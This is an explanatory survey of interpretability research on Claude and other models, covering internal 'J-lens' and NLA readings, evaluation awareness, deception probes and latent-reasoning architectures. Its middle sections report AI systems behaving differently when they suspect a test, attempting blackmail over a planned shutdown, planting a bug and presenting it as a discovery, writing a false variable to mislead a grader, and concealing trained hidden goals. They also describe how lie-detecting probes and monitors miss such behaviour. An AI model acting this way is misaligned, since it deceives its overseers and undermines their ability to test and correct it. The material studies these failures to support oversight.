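After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in J-lens readings taken before Haiku had written anything. Training on thousands of reflections about honesty might have improved behaviour in some other way, so the researchers also removed the vectors for such words. In the invented-bug test, removing them undid most of the trained model's improvement but had no effect on the original model, which is strong evidence that the improvement depended on these concepts.

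The evidence from the other test is weaker. Removing the vectors worsened the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also worsened the original model's by 0.10, so perhaps only 0.08 of the 0.33 total improvement depended on what training had added. The researchers do not yet know how widely the method works, or whether it can teach anything more specific than considering ethical principles.

### How far the comparison with the brain holds

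Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work mostly separately and unconsciously. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory based on networks of neurons, compared it with Anthropic's results at the company's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache), they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research and are particularly struck that the structure emerged from training without anyone designing it.

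Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels in report, flexible use, limited capacity and the separation from routine processing. Their suggestions also led to new experiments. In one, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex suppresses an automatic response.

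The comparison is weaker in other respects:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-none change called ignition. When Claude read a blend of two country names, its later layers settled on one, which looks similar. But Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition not yet fully demonstrated.
- People can typically hold only three or four items in working memory. Holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic makes Claude only moderately worse, so its limits may be different.
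- The brain sustains a thought through loops between regions. A transformer has no such loops within a single run, although its successive layers may play a similar role, and each word it writes feeds into the next run.
- Claude has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that some representations are special in that Claude can report and reason with them. But these representations might reach the rest of the network by many unrelated mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The lens picks out vectors with large effects on later words, so their broad influence is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence from attention heads suggestive but inconclusive, since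 the scores are averages and the heads may carry only fragments of the J-space. They also note that nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate specialised processors, which the theory requires.

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure, which may not hold for other models, and he has no strong view on the comparison with the brain.

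### Access is not the same as experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning, report and control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be in a state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence for something like access consciousness and takes no position on phenomenal consciousness.

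In one of the paper's experiments, researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. Claude used the language of feeling, and "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers they examined. Removing the most active J-lens vectors made the narration mechanical and detached. It had the same effect on Claude's description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, whoever is having it, but these results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

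Some evidence suggests that Claude represents its own situation. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While Claude was still reading the message, the J-lens showed words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous". Before the model was trained as an assistant, the words at that point were about pain. When told to avoid thinking about something, the trained model also had "damn" among its top J-lens words in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the earlier version. This looks like a reaction to its own failure to avoid the thought, but the researchers have not ruled out that the instruction alone produced the word.

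The implications for consciousness depend largely on which theory of it one accepts. Dehaene and Naccache hold that consciousness is simply availability in a global workspace, and they expect the separate problem of experience to disappear once scientists understand the mechanism. Butlin and colleagues regard the study as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found, but they remain very uncertain whether the models experience anything. They argue that theories like global workspace theory were developed to explain why some human brain states are conscious and others are not. Such theories can therefore leave out anything that all human brain states share, such as living cells or a connection to a body, even if experience depends on it.

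They are similarly cautious about whether Claude could suffer. The J-space consists of concepts that Claude can put into words, and for people, thinking that something is bad doesn't by itself feel bad.

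## Can internal readings reveal what a model leaves unsaid?

Safety testers use internal readings to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, whether it is trying to please a grader, and whether training has given it an aim that it conceals. The readings have revealed some of this, but they miss a lot.

### When a model recognises a test

In a safety test, developers put a model in a situation where it could do harm and record what it does. They use the results to predict how the model will behave in real use. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the prediction may be wrong.

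Recognising a test seems to change some models' behaviour more than others'. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which steering models towards or away from test awareness changed how safely they behaved, though not always in the same direction. They also cite a study in which adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

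Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model search its chain of thought for remarks about a test. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Recent cards report fewer such remarks than earlier ones, but as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a model could recognise just as many tests and mention fewer of them. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

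Asking the model afterwards may lead it to combine clues that it had not combined at the time. An internal reading comes from the original run and requires no question. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and plans to keep using them. But the usual measure in system cards is still what the model writes.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested when Opus 4.6 took 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random positions from Claude's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. A description such as "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but one that only described a chemistry exam question did not. Two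 of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time. The team counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

By this measure, Claude was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, which tested whether it would resort to blackmail.

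For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Two of them (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a result just above 5% could easily be noise. The rates of 16% on the destructive-coding test and 26% on SWE-bench Verified are above that range, so they are less likely to be noise.

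The percentages are also hard to interpret because a single description is enough. If each description has a chance p of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p = 0.1%, this is 4.9%. It reaches 16% when p is only about 0.35%, or one description in 290, and sampling more positions would raise it further. A rate of 16% therefore doesn't mean Claude was 16% sure it was in a test. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

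### Checking the readings

Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA-based rate changed too. The comparison with ordinary use was one such check.

In another experiment, researchers steered Claude using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the idea of a test raised the rate and steering away lowered it.

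They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made it and wanted to know which of four compounds it was. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks support the method, but the last two have weaknesses. The steering vector is added to the same activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA may only be describing the vector. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as what Claude believes about it. If the verbaliser guessed that an exam-like text was a test when Claude had not thought so, rewriting the prompts would also lower the rate. So the NLA seems to pick up something related to tests, but Claude may not always have concluded that it was being tested.

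The blackmail test shows that an NLA can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, while an NLA description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the transcripts, however, NLA descriptions showed awareness of a test less often than Claude's writing did. Sampling fifty positions in a response of several thousand tokens can easily miss a short remark, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the descriptions didn't mention a test even at positions right next to Claude's written remarks about one. A low rate of awareness in NLA descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware.

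Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by building a model organism that signals when it suspects it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models, called X100, that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model to keep writing the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. This let them test whether other methods could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They tested three kinds of method, all built for the original Qwen model: ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles. None predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

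This result should make us cautious about such readings, but the symbol is an imperfect label:

| Prompts | Symbol appears when the model is told only that it is an X100 model | Symbol appears when it is also told that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
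| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

When the prompt doesn't announce an evaluation, the symbol appears mostly with questions that look like an exam. In the agentic scenarios it almost never appears, even when the prompt announces an evaluation, so its absence doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the evaluation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about exam questions than about safety tests. It also did not include NLAs.

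### Removing the suspicion

For a tester, it is more useful to know whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects what it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models towards the concept of an evaluation made them more likely to write about one, though the size of the effect varied by model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the opposite intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its measured effect on blackmail.

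The scenario was another version of the blackmail test, in which an executive plans to shut Claude down that day. When Claude read about the executive's affair, the J-lens readings included "leverage" and "scandal". When it read about the shutdown, the readings included "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything, the readings also included words such as "fake" and "fictional".

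The researchers collected 28 words and word fragments of this last kind and removed their J-lens directions at every position in the layers where the J-space operates. Claude then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none in 180.

In most of the remaining runs, Claude still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was only part of why it behaved well. But a developer relying on the original score of zero would have underestimated the risk. Removing so many directions may have affected Claude's judgement in other ways, but the transcripts fit the simpler explanation that it no longer recognised the test. Before the ablation, Claude usually began by calling the situation a test of its ethics, whereas afterwards it treated the shutdown as real.

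### Deception and pleasing the grader

The same J-lens study examined transcripts from earlier audits of Claude models. In one, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a codebase and failed, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readings at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

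In another transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer without explaining why. Internal readings taken as it processed the results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had taken the results for an attack.

NLA readings have also suggested that Claude thinks about how a grader will see its work. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions presented the variable as an attempt to mislead a grader, although Claude never wrote that this was its aim. Anyone reading the code could see that the variable's claim was false, but the motive came only from the NLA descriptions and is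 much harder to check.

They therefore studied reasoning about rewards in a simpler setting, to test whether such a reading reflected something that affected Claude's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment test.

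The researchers then edited the description at the end of the formula so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They steered Claude with the difference in activations, at that position only. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. In one respect, this is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, where the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" contained the word they wanted Claude to write and might just have promoted that word. Here the edit concerned the reward, and Claude changed its choice of number.

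However, the original behaviour is fragile. Small differences in the prompt, or even in the numerical details of the computation, can change whether Claude gives an even number. The researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, the service that outside developers use to run Claude. The experiment supports the reading in that setup, but it gives little evidence of how often Claude puts a reward ahead of a user's request.

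Words about deception in a reading also don't always mean the model intends to deceive. When Claude reported its own answer of 491 instead of the rigged tool's 492, the NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where Claude wrote the number. The researchers think Claude was registering the mismatch, since nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive. In a similar case, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned a wrong result, probably because the system prompt had said users couldn't see tool outputs.

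### Finding a hidden aim

Auditors often notice several strange behaviours without knowing what connects them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

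The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could question the model, read its activations with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, and search its training data. To win, it had to establish that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them, not just that it put chocolate in every recipe.

According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The NLA was not trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but it started as a copy of the model that had learned them.

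This is a clear improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but favours the NLA.

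The NLA did not significantly increase the number of strange behaviours the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, it found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Even with the NLA, an auditor without access to the training data failed at least 85% of the time.

The J-lens also picked up signs of this hidden aim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't show them even in the version that had it. But they were mixed in with ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who didn't already suspect something could easily overlook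 them.

A second model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers made its answers to ordinary coding requests begin with "I", the readings included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common in the readings after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, and an auditor would still need to test the model's behaviour.

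### Detecting lies with probes

An NLA is too slow to read every answer, but a linear probe could do so with little compute. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on the activations of models given honest or deceptive instructions. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

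A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be a problem when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 7% of the flagged answers would be lies.

The usual summary score, AUROC, can be high despite this problem. It is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents reached 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught only 56.8% of cases, and at 1%, only 18.9%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsehood in the text, but nothing that existed only in Gemini's activations.

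A probe may also detect something other than lying. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to give false answers and trained probes that separated these almost perfectly from honest ones. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model had answered correctly. The probes gave these answers equally high deception scores, so they were detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it. Probes trained on one kind of lie often failed on another. Changes of style, such as answering like a pirate, reduced the accuracy of the largest model's probe to chance, though training on several styles restored it, even on new styles.

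Lies are also hard to identify because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that stated a hidden belief in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers. Detectors that didn't read the chain of thought were 81–85% accurate on lies that models were instructed to tell, but 50–65% accurate on these 13 models, where 50% is chance. A model that read the chain of thought reached 82%, but the experiment favoured it because the researchers had chosen beliefs that appeared there.

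Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more flexible probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one test, agents built on Qwen3.5-397B secretly pursued a second task. The researchers compared the probes with Kimi K3, a language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the secret task onwards than Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in real use.

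The advantage of probes over asking the model is less clear. On eight model organisms that denied a hidden goal, the best-studied probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied gave 0.913. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, report a similar result for falsehoods that no researcher had planted. They asked Chinese models about subjects that the models' developers had trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When asked to classify their own answers, the models detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate and used less compute.

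Training that favours harmless readings can make any of these readings less reliable, because the model may learn to produce fewer signs of harmful behaviour without stopping it.

A probe can also miss a hidden goal that is active only in some situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, an invented company, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When it identified a free user, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that may not believe it has the goal. If an auditor questioned the model as a free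 user, the model would deny the goal and the probe would rarely flag the denial.

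## How can a model reason without writing its steps down?

In the models described so far, silent reasoning moves up through the layers and stops at the last one. To take an intermediate result back to the first layer, the model has to write it down. Researchers have built models that can continue without writing, and most of them use one of two designs:

- **Continuous thought:** question → all layers → vector → all layers → vector → all layers → answer
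- **Recurrent depth:** text so far → first layers → middle layers → same middle layers again → last layers → next word

Each continuous thought is a vector that takes up a position in the sequence, where a written word would have been. When a model repeats layers instead, the repetition happens within a single position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that continuous thoughts therefore lengthen the sequence the model has to process, while repeating layers does not.

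### How much one step can pass to the next

A common argument for these designs is that a word carries very little information. Choosing one word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can store 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits. A word piece conveys the full 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 were equally likely, and one that had a probability of one half conveys a single bit. The vector probably falls much further short of its limit. To use all 65,536 bits, later layers would have to respond differently to every possible pattern, including a change in the last digit of one number. The second figure therefore measures storage, not how much useful reasoning a vector contains.

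Besides text, attention also links a model's steps, by letting later positions read the activations of earlier ones. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of this link. In a model with 40 layers, only layers 31 to 40 can read what layer 30 computed at an earlier position, so at most ten layers remain to work on it. The model can send the result through all 40 layers only by writing it as text. Otherwise, it can compute the result again from scratch. The argument for latent reasoning is therefore that it would let more layers work on an earlier result, as well as carry more information between steps.

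### Continuous thought

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. It runs through all its layers, which gives a final activation at the last position.
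3. Normally the unembedding would now turn this activation into a word. Coconut skips that step and uses the activation itself as the next input.
4. After a fixed number of such steps, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

An ordinary model has never received its own final activations as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues start with written solutions and remove one step at a time. Suppose a solution consists of the equations 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first equation, and the model learns to write the other two equations and the answer. Two stages later, six vectors have replaced all three equations.

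The training loss covers only the text that remains, so the vectors don't have to encode the deleted equations as long as they help the model produce what comes next. Because the model doesn't choose any words between the vectors, backpropagation can pass through the whole chain.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that a model trained in stages forgets some of what it learned earlier, so *CODI* trains one model on two tasks in a single stage. As the teacher, the model reads a written solution and gives the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then gives the answer. Training also pulls the student's activations in every layer towards the teacher's at the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's activations reflect the solution, so the student learns to reach a similar state without reading it. *CODI* leaves out the last step of the written solution, because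 the teacher could otherwise copy the result from there and its activations would contain little of the reasoning.

Both teams compared three versions of the same base model, trained to reason in latent steps, to write their steps down, or to answer immediately. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ProsQA contains logic puzzles made of statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The model has to find a path from one category to another.

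| Method, base model and test | Immediate answer | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Coconut, GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.7% | 97.0% | 77.5% |
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |

CODI nearly matched the accuracy of written steps on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but fell six points short on the larger Llama model. It was about 2.7 times as fast as writing only equations and 5.9 times as fast as writing solutions in full sentences.

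Staged training seems to account for nearly all of Coconut's lead of almost 20 points over written steps on ProsQA, the result that looks like the best evidence for latent reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that the vectors help because each can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one path too early. But in a control experiment, they repeated the staged training with a learned filler token in place of each vector, so that nothing passed from the last layer back to the first, and the model still scored 96.6%. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained the models and got a similar result, with 98.0% for Coconut and 95.4% for the filler version. When they removed the vectors from the trained Coconut model, it still scored 97.8%.

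On GSM8K, the vectors do improve accuracy. In the retrained models, Coconut scored 35.7% and the filler version 26.4%. Removing Coconut's vectors cut its score to 7.7%, but this drop probably exaggerates their contribution, because the model had learned to rely on them and could not adapt. The nine-point difference between the two trained versions is a better estimate.

These are old results on easy problems, from models that were tiny by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies both methods to a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is still far smaller than leading commercial models.

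### Recurrent depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats its middle layers. It has only eight distinct layers. The first two turn the text into vectors e, the next four form a core that runs r times, and the last two produce the probabilities for the next word:

s₀ = random numbers
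sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
probabilities = last layers(s_r)

With r = 32, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core receives e again on every pass. If it received the text only at the start, repeated processing could gradually erase information about the question. During training, the researchers drew r at random for each batch, with an average of about 32, so that a user can later choose how long the model computes.

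The model can also vary its number of passes. In one test, it stopped once another pass hardly changed its prediction, which took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Performance on common-sense questions in the HellaSwag benchmark improved little after eight passes, but it kept improving on mathematics and coding problems.

To measure the benefit of recurrence, Geiping and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the recurrent model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems and the single-pass model solved 1.8%. The relative gap was smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, where they scored 80.6% and 73.2%. After 800 billion tokens, the recurrent model reached 34.8% on GSM8K. It wrote out its working in these mathematics tests, so it used the extra passes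 in addition to a chain of thought.

The twin had as many parameters but ran only 8 layers, while the recurrent model ran 132. The comparison therefore shows that the model can use extra passes, but not that repeating layers uses computation better than adding new ones. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text, scored over 60% on the same problems.

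### Larger looped models

The best-known successor is Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. It comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and it runs its entire stack of layers up to four times. After each pass, a small gate estimates the probability λ that the model should stop there. The probability of having stopped by pass n is

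1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops when this exceeds a chosen threshold. If the first three estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops after the third pass.

Zhu and colleagues report that the two versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In separate experiments with artificial data, looping left a model's capacity for storing facts at about 2 bits per parameter but made the model better at combining them. This agrees with Geiping and colleagues' results, in which mathematics improved more than recall. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also reports that looping helps with reasoning. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth, and adding depth by looping had 1.19 times the effect of adding it with new layers.

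However, four passes through a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through a model with 10 billion. A looped model of this size that matches an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model therefore saves memory for the weights but no computation. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, points out that most early studies have this problem. It cites one exception, in which researchers kept the computation per token fixed and found that running a block r times helped about as much as having r^0.46 distinct blocks. Four passes would then help about as much as 1.9 blocks, and the looped model performed worse than an ordinary one. But the looped model also had fewer parameters, which may explain why it did worse.

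*SMELT* therefore compared looped and unlooped models with the same computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier text. This is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In one example, the researchers ran the middle 6 of 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they shortened the vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. This removed parameters, so they increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They trained models with up to 54 billion parameters, and the looped version had a lower prediction error at every size. From curves fitted to these results, they estimate that looping saves 6.8% to 18.0% of training computation. Benchmark results improved more than would be expected from the prediction error alone, and among types of training text, code benefited most.

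This is the best evidence here that looping is worth the extra computation, though the saving is modest. The saving came from running the middle layers only twice, which worked better than running them three or four times. An independent study of models with 6 and 20 billion parameters also settled on two passes. If that holds for larger models, commercial models may use looping for a moderate increase in depth, far from the 132 layers of Geiping and colleagues' design. Press reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

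### Feeding back the word and the vector

A more recent design keeps the written word and adds the vector. In Wang and colleagues' model, each new input combines the word the model has just chosen with the final activation that produced it:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the final activation, e is the word's usual vector, W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies the two results number by number. Since σ gives values between 0 and 1, the word determines how much of each part of the activation gets through. The model writes text as usual, and generating each word takes less than 1% more computation. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also passing on the outputs of individual layers.

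Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. In some settings they also wrote shorter reasoning, as expected if part of the reasoning happens in the vector.

But the feedback increases the computation needed for training, so a fair comparison must give an ordinary model the same amount. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, using models of 60 to 778 million parameters. The result depended on the amount of distinct text available. With 400 tokens per parameter and a compute budget equal to two rounds of ordinary training on that text, models with feedback reached the same prediction error with 44% to 48% less computation. With 12.5 tokens per parameter, they needed 8% more. Today's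 models train on far more than 12.5 tokens per parameter, so the first case is closer to current practice.

Those comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed. Although the vector can store hundreds or thousands of times as much as a word, feedback improved these models' predictions only as much as having 1.10 to 1.19 times as many parameters would. It also used 1.20 to 1.27 times as much computation per training token. According to Huang and colleagues' fitted curves, a larger ordinary model trained with the same computation would predict slightly better in every case. Feedback still has an advantage after training, because the smaller model with feedback takes less computation to run.

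### Why training is difficult

Ordinary language models train quickly because the whole text is known in advance and the computer can process every position at once. With continuous thoughts, the input at one position is the output of the previous one, so training Coconut with n of these vectors takes n + 1 sequential passes. Hao and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown with an approximation. They first run the whole text through the model, then shift all the final activations one position to the right, combine them with the words, and run the whole text again. Each pass handles all positions in parallel. They start with ordinary training and add the feedback only late in the process. When they trained with only one or two passes, the model became unstable if the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three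 passes in 3% of the batches fixed this, and the error then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. They don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

A model may also fail to learn anything useful from its vectors. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained Coconut directly on questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model that answered immediately. Models still need written solutions to learn this kind of latent reasoning.

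Recurrent depth can fail in its own ways during training. Geiping and colleagues' first large run stalled because repeated passes made the vectors at every position nearly identical. Their second run recovered from this, but the model stopped using the result of the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. The third run worked after they changed how the model rescales its vectors and lowered the learning rate. None of these problems had appeared in small models, so a developer could discover them only after paying for a large run.

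In Ouro, the gate that controls when to stop tended to always select the last pass. Later passes usually predict a little better, so the gate selects them more often, they receive more training, and they improve further. Zhu and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the selection across passes, then trained the gate separately to stop when another pass brings little improvement.

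After training, the passes still have to run one after another, which delays every word. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard implementation also stores separate attention data for each pass, so memory use grows with the number of passes. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same memory for several passes without doing worse on a single, fairly easy test of conversation.

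### Passing vectors between models

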